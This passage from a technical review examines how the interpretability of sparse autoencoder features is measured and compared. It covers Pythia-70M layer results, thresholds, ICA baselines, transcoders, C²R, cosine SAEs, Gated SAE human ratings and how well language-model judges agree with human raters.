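The team also looked at nearly identical features that different dictionaries had learned. These scored higher than the SAE average, which might mean that better training would improve the other features too. But explanations for some of them referred to the word "a", or to "as" in comparisons. Dictionaries may agree on such common words simply because they have so many examples to learn from, and these words are also easy to explain.

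### The comparison across all six layers

For their main comparison in September, Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features per method in each layer of the residual stream, using SAEs with 1,024 features each. They returned to top-and-random scoring, and this time the SAE features scored well above the other methods' features in the early layers. The lead shrank in later layers. SAE features scored about the same as ICA by layer 4 and showed minimal improvement over the alternatives in layer 5, the last layer.

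SAE features score much higher than all four baselines in the early layers. Their scores differ only slightly from ICA's in layer 4 and from every baseline's in layer 5, so the evidence for the paper's general claim that SAE features are more interpretable comes mainly from the first few layers.

An average can hide a lot of variation between features. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five features of a layer 1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary:

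| Feature | What GPT-4's explanation describes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Parts of people's names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| 1 | Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| 2 | The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| 3 | The number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| 4 | Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

The average of these five scores is 0.31, but they range from −0.11 to 0.57. The negative score means that GPT-3.5's predictions had a slight tendency to fall when the true activations rose. The explanation with that score is also the vaguest, since it describes an action and almost every sentence contains one. The two highest scores belong to features whose explanations name a particular letter or number, which is easy to look for. Five features are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a dictionary with a high average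 can include features that GPT-4 failed to explain.

The September results remove some of the doubt about the July tie, because the same measure now showed an early-layer lead, but they don't show why the result changed. In July, the team had suspected that their first residual stream dictionaries were poorly trained. They also changed the baselines by setting negative activations to zero for random directions and raw coordinates, which they had apparently not done before. Raw coordinates were well ahead of random directions in July but no more interpretable than them in September. A baseline's apparent quality can therefore depend heavily on choices unrelated to the SAE.

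### Dictionary size and random fragments

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues found that average scores were similarly high across dictionary sizes, even for dictionaries with fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions. Small dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, so a larger dictionary with the same average score accounts for more of what the model represents.

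PCA and ICA are limited to 512 directions here. If a small SAE scores about as well as a large one, that limit probably doesn't explain why PCA and ICA have lower average scores. A high interpretation score also isn't direct evidence for superposition, because an SAE can score highly without finding more directions than the activation space has dimensions.

Cunningham and colleagues also repeated the scoring on random fragments only. All methods scored much lower, but the SAE features still consistently beat the baselines, especially in the early layers. They consider random fragments the better test when there are enough of them, but argue that with only a few hundred tokens, random scoring puts SAE features at a disadvantage because they are active less often than the alternatives. The rule that every random fragment must contain some variation helps SAE features, since it guarantees each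 one at least one activation to predict. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

### Why the lead shrinks in later layers

Cunningham and colleagues suggest the scores decline because either SAEs or the scoring procedure may work less well in later layers. Later features build on earlier ones and may be more complex, and their effect on the model's output is often easier to describe than the text that activates them. GPT-4 also sometimes struggled to notice patterns in the tokens before or after the active one. In the last layer, the team manually found a feature whose direction corresponds to various forms of closing parenthesis in the model's output. A person can easily understand this feature from the output, but GPT-4 is shown only the input during scoring.

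A later study of ICA supports the second explanation. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured how many tokens of preceding text GPT-2 Small and two larger models need before a given component reappears among their strongest. In early layers, most components depended on the current token or the few just before it, while later layers had more components that depended on longer contexts. An explainer can easily miss this longer dependence when it looks at short fragments with a few high activations marked.

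Liu and Han also connect this to kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's variation comes from rare, extreme values. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations of −0.41 to −0.50 depending on the model. In Pythia-70M, Cunningham and colleagues had found that features with higher kurtosis tended to have higher interpretation scores, but only weakly. They report a correlation of 0.24 in their text and 0.15 in their table, so kurtosis would account for about 2% to 6% of the variation in scores. Together, these findings suggest that interpretation scores may slightly favour methods that find features tied to particular words.

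### Whether thresholds explain the difference

An SAE feature has an advantage over a plain direction because it has a learned offset. In practice this offset is always, or almost always, negative, so it acts as a threshold and removes weak activations. A neuron or a PCA direction has no learned threshold, so interference from other features can make it look slightly active on many irrelevant tokens.

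A made-up example shows when this should affect the score. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts that only the fourth of six tokens will activate a feature. The table gives the correlation between that prediction and the feature's activations, first for the raw projections and then after subtracting 1 and setting negative results to zero.

| Fragment | Projections at the six tokens | Score without threshold | Score with threshold |
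|---|---|---|---|
| Strong activation | 0.3, −0.2, 0.4, 5.0, 0.1, −0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Weak activation | 0.3, −0.2, 0.4, 1.5, 0.1, −0.5 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The threshold barely matters in the first fragment because the peak is much larger than the noise. It matters more in the second, which is closer to a typical random fragment.

The July controls in the MLP layer are consistent with this. When the team removed the offsets from the SAE features, the features still scored significantly higher than neurons and random directions on top-and-random scoring, but their explanations became almost useless on random fragments alone. Adding negative offsets of proportional size to the neurons and random directions may have raised their scores slightly on random fragments, but it made no noticeable difference to their top-and-random scores.

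The team suggested that a threshold has two opposing effects on top-and-random scores. It removes noise, which makes activations within a fragment easier to predict. But it also restricts the random fragments to those where the feature is active enough to pass the threshold. Those fragments resemble the top ones, so the two groups are harder to tell apart.

In September, Cunningham and colleagues ran a different control on the residual stream. They allowed only a fixed number of PCA or ICA directions to be active at each token, matching the average number of active features in that layer's SAE. The difference in sparsity explained at most a small fraction of the SAE's lead. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* later reported a similar result for models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Keeping only the most active neurons at each token made neurons more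 interpretable, but they still scored significantly lower than SAE features.

Thresholds therefore seem unlikely to account for the large differences in early layers. Even a small effect could matter in layers 4 and 5, though, where SAEs had little or no lead. The threshold is part of the SAE, so it belongs in a test of which method produces more interpretable features. But a test of whether SAEs find better directions should use the same kind of threshold for every method, or none.

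### The order of the features

In July, the team scored the first features in each dictionary. The order is arbitrary for an SAE or for neurons, but PCA sorts its directions by how much variance they capture. The team found that roughly the first 30 of the 2,048 principal components in the MLP layer were highly interpretable and the rest were no more interpretable than neurons.

Those 30 components are only 1.5% of the total, but they would make up 20% of a sample of the first 150 and 75% of a sample of the first 40. PCA's average is therefore higher than a random sample of its directions would have given. Even so, PCA failed to beat neurons, and correcting the bias would only widen the SAE's lead over PCA. The team wasn't certain whether the same problem applied to ICA.

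### Whether ICA had a fair test

The comparison with ICA is harder to settle because ICA had less data than the SAEs. In July, Cunningham and colleagues ran ICA on about 65,000 activation vectors and PCA on about a million. In September, they ran ICA on about 4 million residual stream vectors, still fewer than the SAEs had, because they hadn't found a working version that ran on GPUs. They doubted that more data would help much, since ICA can't learn more directions than there are dimensions and so has no room for rare features, but they accepted that a better ICA run might beat their baseline.

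The team's own check on dictionary size weakens the first part of that reply. SAEs with fewer features than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, so a lack of room for rare features doesn't by itself imply a low average score.

Liu and Han argue that the real problem was the software. They describe the 2023 baseline as an unoptimised pipeline and report that standard ICA often fails to converge on language model activations. On a million activation vectors from GPT-2 Small, it met the usual convergence test in only two of 12 layers. The test requires every component to settle, so a few unstable ones can cause a whole layer to fail. When Liu and Han scaled each activation vector to the same length and accepted a layer once 95% of its components had settled, ten layers passed. They used less data than Cunningham and colleagues, which suggests the amount of data may not have been the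 main limitation.

Expert annotators examined 150 of the resulting ICA components, 50 chosen at random from each of three models, and labeled 127 with high confidence. They could type in their own test sentences and revise a label until it fit the results, whereas GPT-4 had to write its explanation from five fragments. The audit covered only ICA components and did not include Pythia-70M, so it can't show how a better version of ICA would have scored in the 2023 comparison. But it does make the tie in layer 4 hard to interpret, because the ICA features there matched the SAE's average score even though ICA was slower, used less data and may not have converged.

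## Comparisons between one trained dictionary and another

After SAEs had outscored neurons and PCA in the early layers of Pythia-70M, researchers began to compare learned dictionaries with each other. Differences between dictionaries seem likely to be smaller, since they are trained on similar activations with similar objectives, and three recent variations on the SAE do score close to ordinary SAEs. But transcoders scored more than ten percentage points higher than SAEs on two Pythia models.

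### Transcoders and SAEs

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, with SAEs that reconstruct the output of the same MLP. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from input to output:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

Here x is the MLP's input. W₁ and b₁ give the feature activations, TopK keeps the k largest, and W₂ turns those into a prediction of the MLP's output. W_skip can model the linear part of the MLP's behaviour, so the features can represent the rest.

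The team trained all three kinds of dictionary on Pythia-160M, using the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and scored them. It wrote each explanation from 40 passages, four from each of ten bands of activation strength, so the examples included weak activations as well as strong ones. The team computed fuzzing and detection scores for 500 features per dictionary, testing each feature on 50 active and 50 inactive passages. They ran the simulation test, which takes more compute, on only 50 features and used only the active passages.

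With 32,768 features and k = 32, the SAE scored 74.6% on fuzzing, the plain transcoder 85.4% and the skip transcoder 86.4%, against a chance level of 50%. The three ranked in the same order on detection, with scores of 70.2%, 78.7% and 80.9%, and on simulation, with scores of 0.28, 0.46 and 0.47.

The paper calls the transcoder features "significantly more interpretable" but gives no interval, test or number of seeds for these scores. Even so, chance in the selection of features can't explain the 10.8-point gap. Scores must lie between 0 and 100%, so averages of 74.6% and 85.4% limit how much they can vary. With 500 features per dictionary, the 95% margin on the difference is at most about 5 points, and probably much less. This calculation doesn't cover variation from training, so a second pair of dictionaries trained from different seeds might show a somewhat different gap.

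The skip transcoder's lead on fuzzing was 11.1 points on Pythia-410M, 8.5 on Llama 3.2 1B and 4.1 on Gemma 2 2B. Model size may not explain the decline, because the lead hardly changed between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and the Llama and Gemma dictionaries also differed in size and training text. A prediction for Gemma 2 2B based on the Pythia-160M result would have overestimated the lead almost threefold.

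The cause of the lead is also unclear. The SAE computes its features from the MLP's output and the transcoder from the MLP's input, so the two methods differ in where they read the model as well as in what they learn to predict. An SAE trained on the MLP's input would help separate these effects. Paulo and colleagues recommend that researchers move away from SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and their scores support that. They also suggest considering transcoders in place of residual stream SAEs, partly because SAEs on neighbouring residual stream layers learn very similar features. The interpretation scores don't test this second suggestion, since the team scored no residual stream SAEs.

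The transcoders' advantage was much smaller on the classification tasks in SAEBench. Across six layers of Pythia-160M, average accuracy was about 67% for the SAEs and 70% for the skip transcoders. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs were ahead by 0.9 to 4.0 points in all three layers that had results for both methods. The team also used SAEBench to measure absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. Those results were too noisy to favour either method.

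### When the aim is to lose nothing

Paulo and colleagues also claim that the skip connection improves reconstruction with "no effect on interpretability". On Pythia-160M, the skip transcoder scored higher than the plain one in all four fuzzing and detection comparisons, by 1.0 to 3.6 points. The scores show no sign of a loss in interpretability, but they don't establish that there is no effect.

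Many papers on new SAE designs now use interpretation scores to check that a design meant to improve something else still produces readable features. This is a claim of equivalence, or at least of no meaningful loss, and it needs different evidence from a claim that one method is better. Noisy data make differences hard to detect, so a small study with an unreliable scorer could find "no significant difference" between almost any two dictionaries. To support equivalence, a study has to be precise enough to rule out any difference that would matter.

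#### Jacobian SAEs

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted dictionaries that would show how an MLP turns one set of features into another. They trained one SAE on the MLP's input and a second on its output, and encouraged each output feature to depend on only a few input features. The training loss is:

(input reconstruction error) + (output reconstruction error) + (λ/k²) Σ|Jᵢⱼ|

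Jᵢⱼ is how much output feature i would change per unit of a small change in input feature j. The table of these values is called the Jacobian. With k = 32, at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 of its entries can be nonzero at any one token, and the last term pushes as many of those as possible towards zero.

The team tested the method on Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Using fuzzing scores, they concluded that the features were about as interpretable as those of standard SAEs. This matters because a simple map between uninterpretable features would explain very little. Setting λ to zero gives a baseline of two ordinary SAEs with the same k and dictionary size, so any difference in score can be attributed to the penalty or to chance.

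#### C²R

In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce absorption and the related problem of splitting, in which a dictionary breaks a general concept such as mathematics into separate features for algebra, geometry and so on. They argue that ordinary sparsity penalties encourage both problems because they treat each token separately. C²R adds a penalty computed over a whole batch of tokens.

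Suppose a concept appears at two tokens with strengths 3 and 4. An ordinary penalty on the sum of activations is 7 whether one feature activates on both tokens or two features activate on one each. C²R instead takes the square root of each feature's summed squared activations and adds the results. The penalty is √(3² + 4²) = 5 for one feature and 3 + 4 = 7 for two, so training favours the single feature. To avoid merging unrelated concepts, C²R applies the penalty only to pairs of features with similar directions, and more strongly the more similar they are.

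The main tests used dictionaries of 65,536 features trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The baseline was a BatchTopK SAE, which selects activations across a whole batch, so k is the average number of active features per token. GPT-5-mini judged 128 features per dictionary, using SAEBench's evaluation code. Across five training seeds, C²R cut the absorption rate from 0.191 to 0.066. Average interpretation scores were 0.9311 ± 0.0098 for the baseline and 0.9309 ± 0.0052 for C²R (95% confidence intervals).

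This is good evidence for a tie. Combining the two margins gives about ±0.011 for the difference, so a true gap of much more than one percentage point would be surprising in this setting. The intervals come from separately trained dictionaries, so they also include variation between training runs, which sampling more features from one dictionary would not capture.

Jin and colleagues' other comparisons show how easily a single result could have told a different story. They give no intervals for these, and C²R's lead over the baseline varies from −0.1 to 2.5 points:

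- 1.1 points on layer 20 of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B
- 0.4 points on layer 20 of Llama-3-8B
- 2.5 points on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B
- −0.1 points on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with twice as much training text
- 2.1 points on the same layer with dictionaries trained on the Pile

The other designs also change rank from one setting to another. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, had the highest score on Llama-3-8B but the lowest on Gemma 2 2B with extra training text. Some of these changes may be real effects of the model, layer or data, but only repeated runs could separate them from chance. A paper that reported only layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B could have presented C²R as an improvement in interpretability.

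Adding C²R to a plain TopK SAE produced a larger gain, raising the score from 0.876 to 0.923. Part of that gain may be due to a baseline that scored low by chance, because plain TopK SAEs scored 0.920 with twice as much training text and 0.931 at layer 20.

#### Cosine-scored SAEs

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, changed how an SAE decides which features are active. In an ordinary SAE, a feature's response depends on both the length of the activation vector and how closely its direction matches the feature's. A long vector can therefore activate features that match it poorly. Many transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, which removes most of the information in the length. The new encoder, before its learned offset, calculates:

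eᵇ ‖x‖ᵃ cos θ

‖x‖ is the length of the vector, θ is the angle between it and the feature's direction, and b sets the overall scale. With a = 1, the response is proportional to length, as in an ordinary SAE, and with a = 0 it does not depend on length. Training sets either one value of a for the whole dictionary or a separate value for each feature. In the main experiment, on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, the learned shared value was about 0.26.

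The change had a large effect on what the dictionaries contained but little effect on their interpretability. Averaged over three seeds and eight classification tasks, the accuracy of the best single feature rose from 66.7% for the standard SAE to 81.3% for the version with separate values of a. A Sonnet model from Anthropic described 1,000 features per dictionary and predicted where they would fire. A feature counted as interpretable if at least half of the predictions were right. The share of interpretable features was 20.1% for the standard SAE, 21.3% with a shared value of a, and 19.2% with separate values.

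Naihin and Stambler call the first and last of these figures statistically indistinguishable but give no interval. Treating the features as simple random samples gives a difference of −0.9 points, with a 95% interval from about −4.4 to 2.6. Only 20.1% of the standard SAE's features counted as interpretable, so a loss of 4.4 points would be more than a fifth of them. The data are therefore consistent both with no loss and with a loss large enough to matter to some users.

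The paper also reports p = 0.88 for a separate comparison on layer 27, where dictionaries trained on a tenth as much text had interpretable shares of 40.0% and 37.0% under a rubric from 1 to 5. This p-value means that a difference at least this large would be common if the two methods were equal, which is not strong evidence that they are. If it comes from an ordinary comparison of two percentages, the standard error of the difference would be about 20 points, so the test would miss even very large differences.

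### The reported differences side by side

The table compares the transcoder, C²R and cosine results. Positive differences favour the new design.

| Study | New design and baseline | Model and layer | Features per dictionary | Seeds | Scorer | Difference in points | Interval or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Skip transcoder, SAE | Pythia-160M, layers not reported | 500 | Not reported | Llama 3.1 70B | +11.8 (fuzzing) | Not reported |
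| Paulo and colleagues | Skip transcoder, SAE | Pythia-410M, layers not reported | 500 | Not reported | Llama 3.1 70B | +11.1 (fuzzing) | Not reported |
| Paulo and colleagues | Skip transcoder, SAE | Llama 3.2 1B, layers not reported | 500 | Not reported | Llama 3.1 70B | +8.5 (fuzzing) | Not reported |
| Paulo and colleagues | Skip transcoder, SAE | Gemma 2 2B, layers not reported | 500 | Not reported | Llama 3.1 70B | +4.1 (fuzzing) | Not reported |
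| Jin and colleagues | C²R, BatchTopK SAE | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 128 | 5 | GPT-5-mini | −0.02 (accuracy) | 95% intervals: ±0.52 for C²R, ±0.98 for baseline |
| Jin and colleagues | C²R, BatchTopK SAE | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 128 | Not reported | GPT-5-mini | +2.5 (accuracy) | Not reported |
| Naihin and Stambler | Cosine SAE with separate a, BatchTopK SAE | Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 1,000 | Not reported | Sonnet | −0.9 (share interpretable) | Not reported |
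| Naihin and Stambler | Cosine SAE, standard SAE | Qwen3-8B, layer 27 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 3.0, direction not stated (share interpretable) | p = 0.88 |

The points in different rows can't be compared directly because the papers calculate their scores differently. Jin and colleagues average the judge's accuracy over features, which gives scores around 93%, while Naihin and Stambler report the share of features that pass a threshold, which is about 20% in their main experiment.

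### Why sparsity and dictionary size should match

Two dictionaries can have different scores just because one has more features active at once. If a dictionary has n features and an average of k are active at each token, the average feature is active on a fraction k/n of tokens. With 65,536 features, that is one token in about 6,550 when k is 10, but one in about 820 when k is 80. A feature that is active more often usually appears in a wider range of contexts, so it is harder to describe in a sentence.

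Naihin and Stambler measured this effect by training both kinds of SAE at five values of k and scoring 200 features from each dictionary. The table gives the percentage of features that counted as interpretable.

| | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 40 | k = 80 | k = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 53.0 | 39.5 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 18.0 |
| Cosine SAE | 49.5 | 44.0 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 21.5 |

Cosine and standard SAEs score within 5 points of each other at any one value of k, and neither leads consistently. But a cosine SAE at k = 10 scores 14.5 points higher than a standard SAE at k = 80, and with the k values swapped, the standard SAE scores 23 points higher. It would be wrong to conclude from either comparison that one design is better, because nearly all of the difference comes from k.

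The effect also appears, more weakly, on a small model. When Paulo and colleagues doubled k from 32 to 64 on Pythia-160M, the SAE's fuzzing score fell from 74.6% to 71.8% and its detection score from 70.2% to 67.2%. The 2.8-point drop in fuzzing is larger than the skip transcoder's lead over the plain transcoder at k = 32. The simulation score rose slightly, from 0.28 to 0.30, but this measure used only 50 features.

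Dictionary size matters for a similar reason. Doubling n while keeping k the same halves the average firing rate and gives the dictionary room to split broad features into narrower ones, which may be easier to describe. The effect on the average score isn't always large, since Cunningham and colleagues found similar averages across dictionary sizes on Pythia-70M. Still, matching both settings takes little effort and removes an alternative explanation. The main comparisons in all four papers match them.

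Dictionaries with the same nominal size can differ in how many of their features are alive, and the percentage of live features that are interpretable does not reflect this difference. Naihin and Stambler ran one experiment without the extra loss term that normally keeps features from dying. About 82% of live features in the standard SAE were interpretable, compared with 80% in a version that ignores vector length when choosing features. But the standard SAE had only 3,529 live features and the other had 16,332, so the second dictionary had about 4.5 times as many interpretable features.

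Reconstruction quality also matters when comparing dictionaries. In one experiment, Jin and colleagues removed the rule that limits C²R's penalty to features with similar directions. The interpretation score rose to 0.987, the highest in the paper, but a measure of reconstruction quality fell from 0.963 to 0.844, where 1 is perfect. This measure tracks how well the model's output is preserved when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real activations. The dictionary may have kept what was easy to describe and lost much of the rest.

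Paulo and colleagues guard against this by plotting interpretation scores against how much the model's loss rises when each dictionary's output replaces the MLP's. On Pythia-160M at k = 32, the loss rose by 1.10% for the SAE, 1.23% for the plain transcoder and 0.73% for the skip transcoder. The plain transcoder had a higher interpretation score than the SAE but slightly worse reconstruction, while the skip transcoder did better than the SAE on both.

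## Comparisons by human raters

People can judge a feature by reading the passages that activate it, without a language model to explain or score it. Researchers have used these judgements to compare methods and to check whether automated scores agree with human opinion. Raters found SAE features much easier to interpret than neurons, but saw smaller differences between learned dictionaries. A study of Gated SAEs, which included Pythia-2.8B, reports one of these small differences in enough detail for readers to judge what can be concluded from it.

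### Features against neurons

Bricken and colleagues had one member of their team rate SAE features and neurons from their one-layer transformer without knowing which were which. The rater scored each from 0 to 14, based on their confidence in an explanation, how well the activations and the effect on the model's output fitted it, and how specific it was. The median score was 12 for SAE features and 0 for neurons, so the rater typically couldn't form any hypothesis about what a neuron represented. A stricter or more lenient rater would have affected both groups' scores and probably wouldn't have removed such a large gap.

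In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked crowdworkers to rate the interpretability of SAE features and neurons from Pythia-70M. The crowdworkers rated the SAE features higher than the neurons, and features from the circuits the team had traced higher than randomly chosen features. How researchers select features can therefore change the average rating, even within one dictionary.

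Marks and colleagues also tested human judgement more practically with SHIFT, a method in which a person looks at the features behind a classifier's decisions and removes those that seem irrelevant to the task. The classifier generalised better as a result. SHIFT can also provide a check on human judgement that a rating doesn't, because someone who misreads features will probably remove the wrong ones, and the mistake may show in the classifier's performance.

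### Transcoders and SAEs

Dunefsky reports a blind comparison of transcoder and SAE features from a Pythia model and concludes that transcoders are at least as interpretable to humans as SAEs. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose later reported that skip transcoders scored 11.1 points higher than SAEs on fuzzing for Pythia-410M, which at first seems to conflict with Dunefsky's conclusion.

The two results could easily both be right, because small human studies can't detect differences of that size. If a rater examines 50 features from each method and finds about 80% of each group interpretable, the 95% margin on the difference is about ±16 percentage points. Reducing it to ±5 points would take about 490 features per method, which is a lot for one person to read. Fuzzing scores and human ratings also aren't directly comparable.

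### The Gated SAE study

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues wanted to stop the sparsity penalty from shrinking feature activations. Suppose a feature's true strength and the penalty's weight are both 1. If the SAE gives the feature an activation of f, its loss is (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest when f is ½, so training favours an activation half as large as it should be.

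A Gated SAE separates the decision about whether a feature is active from the estimate of how strong it is:

g = w·x + b₁

m = s(w·x) + b₂

The activation is m if both g and m are positive, and zero otherwise. x is the model's activation vector after subtracting a learned offset, w is a direction that both calculations share, s is a positive scale, and b₁ and b₂ are further offsets. The penalty acts on g but not on m, so it no longer directly shrinks the estimate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that, at many of the places they tested, Gated SAEs needed half as many active features as ordinary SAEs to reconstruct the model's activations about as well.

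This advantage would be worth less if the features were harder to understand, so the team ran a blinded rating study. They used dictionaries for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream in five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Google's Gemma-7B. Five raters judged 150 Pythia features and seven judged 192 Gemma features. The raters were members of the team or colleagues with experience interpreting SAE features.

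Each rater saw the features in random order, without knowing which kind of SAE, layer or part of the model they came from. Because of a debugging problem, raters did know when they were looking at attention features from Gemma, but this didn't reveal the kind of SAE. For each feature, the rater decided whether there was an explanation of its behaviour, particularly on the passages that activated it most, and wrote the explanation down if so. They then answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the feature was interpretable.

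The analysis scored these answers as 2, 1 and 0. It paired each Gated feature with an ordinary SAE feature from the same layer and part of the same model, judged by the same rater. A strict rater would tend to give both features in a pair low scores, so pairing stops differences in strictness from distorting the comparison.

| Features compared | Pairs | Average difference | 90% interval | One-sided p-value |
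|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 171 | 0.13 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.060 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 75 | Not reported | −0.07 to 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-7B | 96 | Not reported | −0.04 to 0.29 | 0.13 |
| MLP outputs | 57 | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Attention outputs | 57 | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Residual stream | 57 | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | 0.59 |

Positive differences favour Gated SAEs. An average difference of 0.13 is equivalent to moving 13 in every 100 features up one step, from "no" to "maybe" or from "maybe" to "yes", and leaving the rest unchanged.

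### What the slight difference supports

The p-value of 0.060 comes from a signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within pairs by size and checks whether the larger ones tend to favour one side. The test is one-sided, so it checks only whether Gated SAEs are better. A two-sided test, which also checks whether they are worse, would give a p-value of about 0.12. Neither p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

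Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that Gated features are at least comparable in interpretability, but they can't definitively say that Gated features are more interpretable. The data support this well. The 95% interval, converted from the 90% interval, is roughly −0.03 to 0.29, so a large average loss of interpretability is unlikely. Ruling out a large loss as unlikely is more useful than showing an improvement, because the study was meant to check that better reconstruction hadn't made features less readable.

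The paper's abstract goes slightly further and describes the two kinds of SAE as "similarly interpretable". The data don't rule out an advantage of 0.26, which is 13% of the scale. Whether a difference that large still counts as similar depends on what the features are for, and the study didn't set a limit in advance on how large a difference would count.

The interval may understate the uncertainty, because the 171 pairs come from only 27 pairs of dictionaries and at most 12 raters, so they may not be fully independent. The ordinary SAEs in the paper's benchmarks also had 50% more features than the Gated ones, to make up for the extra compute that Gated SAEs need in training. If a larger dictionary makes individual features narrower and easier to describe, this would have favoured the ordinary SAEs.

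The Gated SAEs' average lead may also differ between parts of the model. Nearly all of it comes from MLP outputs, where the lead was 0.40, while the other two differences are close to zero. The p-value for MLP outputs would still be below 0.01 after multiplying by three to correct for testing three parts. But a direct test of whether the lead varied between parts gave p = 0.047, which is weak evidence because the team also looked for variation by layer and by rater. The MLP result is best treated as a hypothesis for a new study, which could collect ratings only for MLP outputs.

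The raters may also have applied different standards. A test for differences between raters gave p = 0.03 on Gemma and 0.13 on Pythia, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues take as weak evidence that the labels are partly subjective. Pairing largely protects the comparison within their study from such differences, but it isn't safe to compare one group's average rating with another's.

### Whether a language model can stand in for people

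Few teams can have people rate every dictionary they train, so some check their automated judge against people on a small sample. Jin and colleagues, whose C²R penalty had almost no effect on interpretation scores in their main test, checked GPT-5-mini this way. They recruited three annotators from a university and gave them 30 features from ordinary BatchTopK SAEs and C²R versions, all from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

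The annotators acted as both explainer and scorer. For each feature, they read the same activating passages given to the language model, wrote an explanation of up to 30 words, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. Each annotator made 450 predictions across 30 features.

| Annotator | Predictions matching GPT-5-mini | Approximate disagreements | Correlation between scores |
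|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 10 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 96.7% | 15 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 97.6% | 11 | 0.86 |
| Average | 97.3% | 12 | 0.74 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-mini is a suitable substitute for human evaluators. However, a correlation of 0.74 means that one set of scores accounts for only about 55% of the variance in the other, so the agreement is weaker than the almost perfect match rate suggests.

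The two numbers differ because the match rate counts individual predictions, many of which are easy. In the example prompt that Jin and colleagues print, the explanation describes words for round or circular shapes. Five of the 15 passages plainly mention something round, such as a circular bezel or a crater, and nine have nothing to do with shape. The remaining passage is difficult because it uses "round" for a stage of a racing competition, so a judge has to guess whether the feature responds to the word or to the meaning. Two judges could disagree about that passage and still match on the other 14.

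The correlation instead depends on whether the two judges give high and low scores to the same features. When nearly all predictions are right, features differ only by a few mistakes, and the correlation depends on where those mistakes fall. Suppose a language model and a person each judge 15 passages for ten features and make the following numbers of mistakes:

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Each of the other seven |
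|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If both make the same mistake on feature A, they disagree on only two of the 150 predictions (98.7% agreement), but the correlation between their scores for the ten features is only 0.38.

Correcting the match rate for chance agreement would not reveal this problem. If both judges answer "yes" to a third of the passages, they would agree 56% of the time by chance. A match rate of 97.3% is about 94% of the way from there to perfect agreement, but much of the agreement is on passages that almost anyone would classify correctly.

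With only 30 features, the correlation is also uncertain. For an annotator with a correlation of 0.74, the 95% interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.87. That range includes the values for all three annotators, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

The study gives good reason to trust GPT-5-mini to distinguish a clear feature from an uninterpretable one, but less reason to trust small differences between dictionaries. Jin and colleagues report agreement for the two kinds of SAE together, so we can't tell whether the annotators would have ranked them in the same order as the model did. On average, the annotators and the model disagreed on 2.7% of predictions, which is more than any gap between C²R and its BatchTopK baseline. Disagreements that affect both dictionaries equally would cancel out, but a tendency to misjudge one kind of feature might not.

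Jin and colleagues also repeated the scoring with the larger GPT-5. It ranked five SAE designs in the same order as GPT-5-mini did, but C²R's lead over the baseline rose from 0.31 to 0.57 points. Agreement between two models from the same company is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since the models may make the same mistakes.

### Ratings of features from several layers

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, checked a different kind of automated judgement, in which GPT-4o rates features from 1 to 5. Their method, RouteSAE, uses one dictionary for several layers. A small network called a router receives the sum of those layers' residual stream vectors, selects one layer for each input, and passes that layer's activations to a TopK SAE.

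On Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-4o gave RouteSAE features an average rating above 4.4 at every sparsity setting. The average for features from an ordinary TopK SAE fell from just over 4.0 to about 3.7 as more features were active at once. At k = 64, Shi and colleagues report a 22.3% higher rating for RouteSAE. Each average comes from 100 features, and the researchers call the results indicative rather than definitive because both the choice of features and GPT-4o's ratings involve chance.

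Human annotators checked GPT-4o's ratings by scoring 100 RouteSAE features using the same activating passages and instructions. The annotators and GPT-4o labelled nearly the same percentages of features as low-level, high-level or impossible to make out. For most features, the human and GPT-4o ratings differed by less than two points.

Neither result shows close agreement on individual features. Two judges could each call half the features low-level and half high-level while disagreeing about every one. A difference of less than two points is also a loose standard when most ratings are near the top of the scale. If each judge tossed a coin to choose between 4 and 5, their ratings would never differ by more than one point, but the correlation would be about zero.

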